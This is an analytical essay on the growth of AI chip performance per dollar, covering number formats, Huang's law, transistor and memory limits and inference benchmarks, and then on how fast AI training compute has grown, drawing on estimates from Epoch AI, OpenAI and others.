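His result is close to the 40 percent a year that Epoch AI's data imply when the GB300's gains from shorter number formats are excluded. But the same costs would give 33 percent a year if the systems were two and a half years apart.

A second calculation for whole systems at first seems to contradict Nesov's. Patel and Nishball (2025) reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that a large cloud company paid about $250,000 for an H100 server with its share of networking and storage, or $31,000 per chip. A GB200 rack cost $3.9 million on the same basis, or $54,000 per chip. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so it provides only about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar. Over two years, that would be growth of 20 percent a year.

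But this comparison uses the H100's 2025 price, when the chip was no longer new. By then an H100 server cost around $190,000 before networking and storage, whereas SemiAnalysis had put it at about $270,000 in 2023. At the 2023 price, with the other items unchanged, the GB200's advantage grows to 1.9-fold, or just under 40 percent a year. A company choosing a chip in 2025 needs the lower number. Measuring progress over time means pricing each system when it was new, and on that basis the two calculations agree.

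Running costs make little difference to the comparison. Patel and Nishball found that the total cost of buying and running a GB200 was about 1.6 times that of an H100, close to the ratio of 1.6 to 1.7 for capital cost alone. The GB200 draws 1,200 watts and the H100 draws 700, but electricity is a small part of the total cost.

All of these calculations use peak speed, so they leave out changes in utilisation. Patel and Nishball trained a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, utilisation with 16-bit numbers rose from 34 to 54 percent, so the same chips did over 50 percent more work. Calculations based on peak speed can also count a new chip's speed before the chip is ready for large training runs. In August 2025, when Epoch AI's average had already doubled, Patel and Nishball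 reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, because its software was immature and its hardware unreliable.

The difference is much larger for inference, which means running a model after training. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of generating text with a Chinese language model. At July 2026 prices, an hour on a GB200 cost 1.6 times as much as an hour on an H100, but generating the same amount of text cost 7 to 20 times less. The GB200's advantage was largest when each user received text fastest.

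In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured another fivefold gain per dollar with the same model on early samples of the next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak speed per dollar is therefore a poor guide to the cost of using AI, though it is more useful for estimating training compute.

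### The P100 and the H100 in different number formats

The P100 ($5,700 in 2016) and the H100 ($34,000 in 2022) show how much the measured gain per dollar depends on the number format.

Nvidia (2016) rated the P100 at 9.3 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 18.7 trillion for 16-bit. The chip had no faster 8-bit mode; Nvidia's *Tesla P100 PCIe GPU Accelerator* lists only 64-, 32- and 16-bit tasks. Nvidia's H100 data sheet gives 67 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion for 16-bit and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit.

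The last two values, marked with an asterisk, assume sparsity, a mode that skips some of the arithmetic when enough of a network's numbers are zero. According to a footnote on another data sheet from Nvidia (2024), the speeds are half as high without sparsity, so the ordinary ratings are 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion.

For 32-bit numbers, the calculation per dollar is:

P100: 9.3 × 10¹² ÷ 5,700 ≈ 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar

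H100: 67 × 10¹² ÷ 34,000 ≈ 2.0 billion FLOP/s per dollar

The gain is about 1.2-fold. The next table shows the same calculation for other formats, along with annual growth over the six and a quarter years between the two releases. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Format on the P100 | Format on the H100 | P100 (billion FLOP/s per dollar) | H100 (billion FLOP/s per dollar) | Gain | Growth per year |
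|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2× | 3% |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 3.3 | 29 | 8.9× | 42% |
| 32-bit | 16-bit | 1.6 | 29 | 17.8× | 59% |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 3.3 | 58 | 17.7× | 58% |
| 32-bit | 8-bit | 1.6 | 58 | 35.7× | 77% |

The same two chips at the same prices thus give growth rates from 3 to 77 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure of seventeen times as much computation per dollar roughly matches the two rows in which the H100 uses numbers half as long as the P100's. The small difference may come from the version of the P100. Nvidia also sold a faster module, rated at 10.6 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 21.2 trillion for 16-bit numbers, and at those speeds the gain would be just under 16-fold.

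Comparing different formats is reasonable here because users switched to shorter numbers. Nvidia wrote in an overview of the P100 that training typically used 32-bit numbers at the time. Training with 16-bit numbers is common on the H100.

Mistakenly comparing the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity against the P100's ordinary 16-bit speed also gives 17.7. Epoch AI probably did not do this, since its *AI Chip Sales* counts only speeds without sparsity.

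Measured in TPP, the gain is 8.9-fold, the same as when both chips use 16-bit numbers, because TPP multiplies by the number of bits, which cancels the benefit of the 8-bit format. The figure of seventeen and the rate of 49 percent are therefore based on different measures of performance.

Some long-run series avoid the problem by using one number format throughout. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed and launch prices adjusted for inflation. This makes old and new chips comparable, but 32-bit speed has become a poor measure of performance on AI work. The GB200 is only about a third faster than the H100 in that format. At Epoch AI's prices of about $37,000 for the GB200 and $30,000 for the H100, the GB200's 32-bit performance per dollar is 8 percent higher before adjusting for inflation, while its performance per dollar on the TPP scale is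 more than twice as high.

### How Epoch AI's other rates fit together

Epoch AI publishes several rates of hardware progress, and at first sight they conflict:

| What grows | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations per second per dollar, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | Epoch AI |
| Performance per dollar across chip generations | Since the early 2010s | 32% (doubling every 2.5 years) | Epoch AI |
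| Speed per chip, 16-bit numbers | Chips released up to 2025 | 36% | Epoch AI |
| Speed per chip, AI performance | Since 2015 | 60% | Epoch AI |

The 32 percent comes from an overview of AI chips that Epoch AI updated in November 2026, so the 49 percent did not simply replace it. According to the overview, Blackwell continues the pattern. Rahman (2024) gave a similar estimate for Epoch AI in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. For its server-based comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. It adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, not consumer prices.

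The two rates per dollar are compatible because they cover different periods. The long-run rate averages over good and bad changes of generation, while the 49 percent rate covers only the move to Blackwell. Adding one earlier generation, by measuring from the A100 to the GB300, lowers the recent rate to 30 percent a year, which is close to the long-run rate. A rate between 30 and 40 percent is therefore better supported for a forecast that spans several generations, although 49 percent better describes what buyers got for their money between 2023 and 2025.

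The 36 percent growth in speed per chip is harder to understand because it is slower than the 49 percent growth in speed per dollar. Chips have become more expensive, so speed per dollar should grow more slowly than speed per chip. The main explanation is tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks use. Epoch AI describes their contribution as an additional improvement on top of the 36 percent.

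Comparing the P100 with the H100 shows how much tensor cores contribute. The H100's ordinary circuits perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, seven times as much as the P100, which is growth of 36 percent a year. Its tensor cores perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which raises the growth to 89 percent a year. The trend for ordinary circuits is somewhat uncertain, because Epoch AI put the growth in raw speed at only about 20 percent a year when it introduced its hardware database.

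Growth of 60 percent a year in AI performance per chip is consistent with growth of 32 percent a year in performance per dollar if chip prices rose about 21 percent a year (1.60 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 1.21). After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, an increase of 20 percent a year.

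## What makes AI chips improve, and whether it can continue

AI chips get faster for several unrelated reasons. Manufacturers fit more transistors onto the same area of silicon, and designers devote more of those transistors to neural network arithmetic and use numbers with fewer bits. Companies also join several pieces of silicon in one package, attach faster memory and link more chips together. A trend such as 60 percent annual growth in AI performance per chip combines many of these gains, some of which can happen only once. Whether the trend can continue depends on how much each source has contributed and how much more it can add.

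### Huang's law

The 25-fold gain in five years behind Huang's law comes from a 2018 speech by Nvidia's Jensen Huang about simulations of molecules, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about computer chips. Huang credited Moore's law with a tenfold gain in the same time, or 58 percent a year, which is well above Moore's own rate of 41 percent.

Later versions of the law are about AI. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, presented a thousandfold gain over about a decade in the speed at which a single chip runs a trained model. He split it into four factors that multiply to 1,000. The shares in this table are logarithmic, so that they add up to 100 percent:

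| Source of the gain | Factor | Growth per year over 11 years | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 29% | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 26% | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 7% | 10% |
| All four | 1,000 | 87% | 100% |

The Chip Letter counts eleven years, from 2012 to 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* counts ten, which raises the total improvement to a doubling every year and the improvement from manufacturing alone to almost 10 percent a year. During this time Nvidia moved from a "28 nanometre" manufacturing process to a "5 nanometre" one. By Dally's figures, better manufacturing alone would have improved AI chips far more slowly than 25 percent a year.

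But his factor of 2.5 probably understates what manufacturing contributed. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, and a commenter on the Tom's Hardware article objects that 2.5 leaves out this growth in density. The circuits behind the other gains also need transistors, so without the newer processes, designers would have had much less room for them.

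The headline number also compares different number formats, which Del Sozzo and colleagues object to, and includes the gain from sparsity, which not every network can use. Without those two factors, the gain is about 31-fold, or 37 percent a year, less than half the headline rate.

Joel Hruska argued on the technology site ExtremeTech in 2020 that Huang's law couldn't exist independently of Moore's law, that a few years of data weren't enough to declare a law, and that manufacturers were using up the easy improvements. The Chip Letter considers the objection about limited data outdated but largely accepts the one about easy improvements. It proposes a weaker law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law, but at a rate that declines over time.

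### Smaller transistors

Smaller transistors let a designer put more arithmetic units on the same area. The density of logic, the circuits that calculate, is still rising. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, advertised about 1.6 times as much logic per area for the main version of its 3-nanometre process as for its 5-nanometre process. (These names no longer describe any real dimension of the transistor.)

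New processes now arrive more slowly, however. TSMC began volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025. If each generation raises logic density 1.6-fold, density grows 26 percent a year when generations are two years apart, but only 17 percent when they are three years apart.

The memory cells on the chip, which hold data close to the arithmetic units, have hardly shrunk. Those in TSMC's main 3-nanometre process are the same size as those in its 5-nanometre process. Suppose half of a chip's area is memory and half is logic. If the logic shrinks 1.6-fold and the memory doesn't shrink, the design still needs 81 percent of its old area (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.6), so the manufacturer can fit only 1.23 times as much on the same silicon.

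Manufacturing cost is a separate limit. Flamm's idealised halving of the cost per transistor depends on the cost of processing a given area of silicon staying about the same. That cost has risen because newer processes need more steps and more expensive machines. If a new generation offers 1.6 times the density but each wafer costs 1.3 times as much, a dollar buys 1.23 times as many transistors, which over three years is a gain of 7 percent a year.

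Physical limits must eventually stop transistors from shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* lists several, including electrical noise from heat, electrons tunnelling through barriers meant to stop them, and random variation in the light that prints the patterns. Published estimates of the smallest workable transistor range from about 0.7 to 3 nanometres, and 0.7 is roughly the size of a silicon atom. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that the shrinking of chip features would slow and level off around 2028.

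### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

Epoch AI used these limits to forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) explained almost all the progress. It then extrapolated both trends until each reached a limit.

Epoch AI's calculation used two limits, the physical limit on transistor size and the smallest number of transistors that a useful core needs. The lowest number per core in the data was about 600,000, or about 2.4 million among GPUs used in machine learning. Because neither limit is known exactly, Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different values. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and cores stop getting smaller in 2033. The results put the end of progress between 2027 and 2035, at a peak speed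 of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This peak is for 32-bit numbers on a chip's ordinary circuits, without tensor cores. On that measure, Nvidia's chips have nearly reached the lower end of the range. The H100 is rated at 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and the GB200 at roughly 9 × 10¹³. The upper end is about eleven times the GB200's figure.

Designers have put their additional transistors into tensor cores, which the forecast excludes. This explains the small step from the H100 to the GB200, which could otherwise look like an early sign of the plateau. With 16-bit numbers, the GB200's tensor cores reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This doesn't refute the forecast, which uses a different measure, but it means that 32-bit speed could level off while chips keep getting better at AI.

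The dates are also uncertain because Epoch AI assumed that transistors would keep shrinking as fast as they had over the previous 15 years. If they shrink more slowly, chips will reach the physical limit later, which delays the plateau but also means slower growth until then. Epoch AI also left out three-dimensional designs, which stack layers of circuits, and acknowledged that designers might learn to build cores from fewer transistors once shrinking ends.

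Epoch AI's forecast gives the limit as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years, but this appears to be the total per GPU. A GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) performs about 10²² FLOP. At a price of $10,000 per GPU, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

Other estimates that Epoch AI cites allow for more improvement. The writer Veedrac argued in 2021 that transistor density could probably still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. At 25 percent a year, that would take 13 to 21 years. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who also counted specialised designs and cheaper production, expected the price of computation to level off only after falling about a millionfold from its 2020 level.

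### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Tensor cores save energy and space by doing more work per instruction. Whenever a chip executes an instruction, it has to fetch it, decode it and move the data into place. For a single multiplication, this overhead can cost much more energy than the arithmetic. Nvidia's 2012 chips did at most one multiplication and one addition per instruction. A later generation added an instruction that combined four products, and tensor cores then multiplied whole blocks of numbers at once. Dally credits these changes with the factor of 12.5. (Tom's Hardware attributes it to the mixed 8- and 16-bit formats of the Hopper generation, but Dally's own words in The Chip Letter describe the instructions.)

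Larger instructions save energy by spreading the overhead over more operations, so they save almost nothing more once the overhead per operation is small. Suppose the overhead of an instruction uses as much energy as ten operations. With one operation per instruction, each operation uses 11 units of energy, including its share of the overhead. With 100 operations per instruction, it uses 1.1 units, a tenfold improvement. With 10,000, it uses 1.001 units, a further gain of only about 10 percent.

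Using shorter numbers helped even more. The area of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 to 8 bits can shrink it up to 16-fold, which matches Dally's factor. Whole chips usually gain less, about a doubling each time the number of bits halves, because wires and memory shrink only in proportion to the number of bits.

This source is nearly exhausted. Blackwell chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. Designers compensate for the coarse steps by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, but the scale factors take up memory. Only two halvings remain to get from 4 bits to a single bit. Even if both worked and each doubled the speed, the gain would be fourfold. Spread over ten years, that is 15 percent a year, about half the rate that number formats contributed during Huang's decade.

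Even switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers often speeds up a chip by less than the nominal factor of two. The cloud company Akamai tested a smaller Blackwell chip that it offers to customers, using a language model with 49 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The switch increased the text generated per second by a factor of 1.32. Training usually needs more precision than running a finished model, so developers who train with 16-bit numbers gain nothing from faster 4-bit circuits.

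Dally still sees opportunities in simpler number formats and sparser models. Sparsity might offer larger remaining gains than lower precision, since a network could in principle skip much more than half of its arithmetic. But developers would first have to build models that work well with so many zeros.

### Larger packages

Manufacturers have also increased the amount of silicon per chip. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, and the H100 already fills most of that area. Nvidia therefore built Blackwell from two pieces of silicon, called dies, joined so closely that software can treat them as one chip.

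Most of Blackwell's improvement in 16-bit speed comes from using two dies instead of one. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but each of its dies is only about 1.26 times as fast. It also draws more power, so its speed per watt is only 1.46 times as high.

Larger packages can keep raising the speed per chip for some time, but twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much to make. Computing per dollar improves only if the seller accepts a lower margin or the larger package saves money elsewhere, such as on cables and servers. A package with more dies also needs more electricity and cooling. Growth in speed per chip is therefore a weaker sign of technical progress than it was when each chip was a single die.

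### Memory and links between chips

A chip can reach its peak speed only if memory delivers data fast enough. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters of 8 bits each, spread over 20 H100s. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chips perform two operations per parameter, or 3.2 trillion in all, which takes about 0.05 milliseconds. But they also have to read all 1.6 terabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 27 milliseconds at a combined 60 terabytes per second, so they run at only about 0.2 percent of their peak speed.

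The example assumes 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. At the H100's ordinary 8-bit rating of about 2 × 10¹⁵, the arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds, which is still a tiny part of the total.

The usual remedy is to process many requests at once, so that the chips read each parameter once and use it for every request. With these numbers, more than 300 requests have to share each read before the arithmetic takes as long as reading memory. Training processes many tokens together, so it comes much closer to peak speed. Sharing reads helps less when conversations are long, because the chips also store a record of each conversation and have to read each record separately.

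Nvidia's H200 shows the value of memory because it combines the H100's die with larger and faster memory. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, the H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100 but generates up to 1.9 times as much text per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. A measure based on peak speed would show no progress between the two chips.

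SemiAnalysis reports that the rate at which GPUs can read memory rises two- to threefold per generation, similar to the 2.5-fold rise in arithmetic speed from the H100 to the GB200. But the delay before requested data arrives hasn't improved. That delay matters most when a user wants each token very quickly, because the chip then has little other work to do while it waits.

Memory supply is another constraint. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies next to the processor and takes considerably more silicon per bit than ordinary computer memory. In 2026 demand for it exceeded what manufacturers could produce, and prices rose for both kinds of memory. A shortage like this reduces how much computing a dollar buys without making any chip slower, and the effect should reverse if manufacturers add enough capacity.

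Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Many of these models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The subnetworks are on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange data and are idle while they wait for it. *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, a comparison by the analyst firm Signal65, found that all eight-GPU systems, from both Nvidia and AMD, reached a performance ceiling once a large mixture-of-experts model needed more than one server. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks postpone the problem by connecting 72 GPUs with fast links.

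### Progress that FLOP/s does not measure

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, a measure that takes memory and links into account. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents. The standard task has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new tokens per request, so the chip stores and reads a lot of data for relatively little arithmetic.

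Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 serves 8 times as many requests as an H200, although its 16-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"). The GB300's lead over the H100 should be even larger, because the H100 has the same die as the H200 but less memory.

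Applied to all AI chips sold so far, the index gives the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents that Epoch AI found between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90 percent interval: 4.2 to 5.1). Peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Both increases came mostly from buying more chips, so neither is a rate of technical progress. Their ratio is more informative, showing that for each unit of peak speed, the average chip in use could serve about 1.8 times as many requests as a year earlier.

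Blackwell chips account for most of this change. They supplied 73 percent of the capacity for agents but only 50 percent of the peak computing capacity. Per unit of peak computing capacity, they provided about 2.7 times as much capacity for agents as the other chips did on average.

The index estimates what the hardware could do and ignores how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a large Chinese language model, the GB300 achieved only about half the estimated output. The comparison between chips would still hold if older chips fell short by the same proportion.

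Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, will serve only 2.2 times as many requests per chip as the GB300.

Nvidia's own comparisons are much more favourable. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as much text per megawatt as the GB300. It also claims that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much as the H200 with one model and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. The 30-fold figure applies at 160 tokens per second for each user. The GB300 may be close to its limit at that speed and so able to serve few users. The 80-fold figure probably also reflects the limits of the older system, in this case the H200. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes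 even at 4 bits each, but the eight H200s in the comparison hold only about 1.1 terabytes.

Another such result comes from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that the GB300 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. According to the news site Forkast, Artificial Analysis developed the benchmark with Nvidia. Real workloads have made it useful to measure more than FLOP/s, but a seller can choose the model and speed that make its newest product look best.

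### Dettmers' argument that GPUs will stop improving

Tim Dettmers, a professor and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that much progress remains. He is known for methods that let people run and adapt models using numbers only a few bits long. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that Nvidia has since added features that can each improve performance only once. These include 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

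He adds that shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of moving data. Memory therefore takes up a growing share of the chip, and additional arithmetic units would sit idle for lack of data. He thinks future designs will mostly trade one advantage for another, such as giving up memory for more computation. He sees useful gains left in racks and data centres, but expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027.

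From the P100 to the H100, 32-bit computing per dollar grew only 3 percent a year, which supports Dettmers. But a fairer test of his date starts with a chip that already had most of the features on his list. The V100, which went on sale in 2017, had 16-bit tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, and its peak was 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The GB200 is 20 times as fast on tensor cores in the same 16-bit format. It costs about $37,000, which is 6.5 times the P100's 2016 price of $5,700. If the V100 cost at least as much as the P100, computing per dollar grew at least threefold from the V100 to the GB200, or at least 15 percent a year over about eight years.

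So GPUs did not stop improving in 2018, though this lower bound is well below the rates that include gains from shorter numbers. The 2026 evidence for Dettmers's view is also mixed. The fivefold gain per dollar that Ibarra and colleagues measured on Vera Rubin suggests that improvements to whole systems have not run out yet. But Epoch AI's estimate of a 2.2-fold gain per chip, after an 8-fold one, is what we would expect if the large, easy steps were ending. Dettmers is most convincing on number formats, the subject he knows best.

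Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers greatly underuse current chips and that designing software and hardware together can deliver the next tenfold gain. Better utilisation alone cannot provide a tenfold gain in training, because a developer at 30 percent of peak speed could gain at most 3.3-fold, and one at 54 percent less than twofold. Generating text offers far more room for improvement, as the example with 0.2 percent utilisation shows. In both cases the gains are one-time, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent.

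### Whether progress accelerates over the long run

Some people think analysing individual technologies misses the larger pattern. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil traced computing per dollar back through vacuum tubes, relays and mechanical calculators. He found it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Such growth is super-exponential, meaning the growth rate rises. In Kurzweil's account, a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit, so the limits of transistors would not end the trend.

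The Chip Letter notes that people have long forecast the death of Moore's law, and engineers have kept finding ways to extend it. That history justifies some caution about predictions that it will end. AI chips also fit the idea that one source of improvement replaces another, since matrix units and shorter numbers became the source of gains when clock speeds stopped rising.

But computing per dollar has not kept accelerating since 2001. If it had, it would now be growing by more than 100 percent a year, and Epoch AI's rates for AI chips are less than half that. Kurzweil's early data also depend on comparing very different machines, such as hand-operated calculators and electronic computers, by a single measure of speed. His curve is therefore weak evidence that hardware will improve faster and faster, even if he is right that progress can outlast the transistor.

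## How fast training compute has grown

Until about 2010, the compute used to train a single AI model grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Since then it has grown four- to fivefold a year, far faster than computing per dollar on any measure. These rates are based mostly on estimates, because developers often don't publish their training compute.

### Estimating training compute

When a developer discloses the size of a model and the amount of training data, researchers can count the arithmetic. For each token of text, a language model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass, which produces a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Together they give a rule of thumb:

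Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses this rule for a model with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to each other, because attention typically took less than 10 percent of the compute in these models. For a mixture of experts, the rule includes only the parameters that are active for a given token.

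Training compute can also be estimated from the chips used, the training time and the utilisation, as Epoch AI did for iGPT-L. In *Estimation*, which documents its database of models, Epoch AI prefers counting arithmetic operations where possible, because developers rarely report utilisation. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent for large training runs.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* works out several models both ways. One is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its developers showed it 1.2 million images 90 times each, and it performs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. An image network uses the same parameter many times per image, so the calculation starts from the multiply-adds instead of the parameters:

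1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, and the factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. The developers also reported that training took five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed 33 percent utilisation, which gives:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.33 × 5.5 × 86,400 s ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

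OpenAI's two estimates differ more, by about 40 percent, for a much larger project in which a program searched for good network designs. OpenAI aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

Meta disclosed more about Llama 3 than is usual, so estimating the compute for its largest training run takes less guesswork. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest model has 405 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and measured about 400 trillion FLOP/s on each, or roughly 40 percent of the peak. At that speed, the full cluster performs 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would take 67 days to complete the training, compared with about 13 hours for GPT-3's.

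For many commercial models, neither the size nor the hardware is public, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test results. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the other model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a language model from China, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true value was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

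The method also fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering, so Epoch AI doesn't use those scores to infer training compute.

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to every estimate in the database. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Such errors are large for a single model, but they matter less for a trend across many models and several years, as long as they don't all go in the same direction.

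### From Moore's law to a doubling every few months

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone models going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, or grew 48 percent a year. This estimate is based on only 19 models from those six decades. Its interval of 17 to 29 months corresponds to growth of 33 to 63 percent a year, a range that includes the 41 percent of Moore's law.

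OpenAI had found a similar doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012. It suggested that this pace reflected limits on how much compute researchers could use and limited willingness to pay for larger experiments. The booms and busts in AI funding are barely visible in the data.

Growth then became much faster. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had risen more than 300,000-fold. This is more than tenfold a year. OpenAI wrote that Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given only a 7-fold increase. A copy of the text at AI Impacts shows that the post originally gave a 12-fold increase, based on a doubling every 18 months, a version of Moore's law that does not come from Moore.

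The 3.4-month doubling soon stopped. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that held the record in 2017. If the doubling had continued, the record would have risen several hundredfold between late 2017 and GPT-3's release. The researcher Alex Lyzhov therefore argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

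Sevilla and colleagues attribute the contradiction to small samples. OpenAI had 15 models, and Lyzhov added seven. AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, so the trend looks very steep when the data end with it and almost flat when they start with it. The larger dataset also gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for roughly the same years, so OpenAI's calculation was correct. But it was a mistake to expect so short a period to represent the long-run trend.

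In the larger dataset, training compute doubled about every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, or grew 4.4-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to split the models into two groups. Compute for ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months. A small group of very large models, starting with an early version of AlphaGo in 2015, used about 100 times as much compute, but that compute doubled only every 10 months. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they chose these very large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. The group has only 16 models, so its slower growth could also be noise.

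### How the choice of models and years changes the rate

Epoch AI later dropped this division. In a 2024 update with three times as many estimates, it defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. It also measured all "notable" models, a broader group that includes highly cited models, record-setting ones and widely used products.

The training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models the rate was 5.3-fold, but it slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Epoch AI summarised the recent trend as four- to fivefold a year.

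The slowdown may have happened because early developers had plenty of unused computing power. A laboratory could move from one graphics card to a few dozen without building anything new, but training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required a large dedicated cluster. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it.

The rate after 2018 also depends on whether two closely related models, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, are counted. Epoch AI left them out of its estimate of 4.2-fold a year because they are unusual in having used most of their compute to generate training data by playing games against themselves. Including both lowers the estimate to 3.3-fold a year. After five years, compute growing at the higher rate would be more than three times as large as compute growing at the lower one.

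The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Part of this growth could happen only once, because developers had started with small language models and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed around mid-2020, when GPT-3 caught up with the largest models in any field, and was about 5-fold a year afterwards, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

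The following table shows how far the rates differ. The growth factors and doubling times are equivalent ways of stating each result.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 milestone models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 15 well-known large models | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
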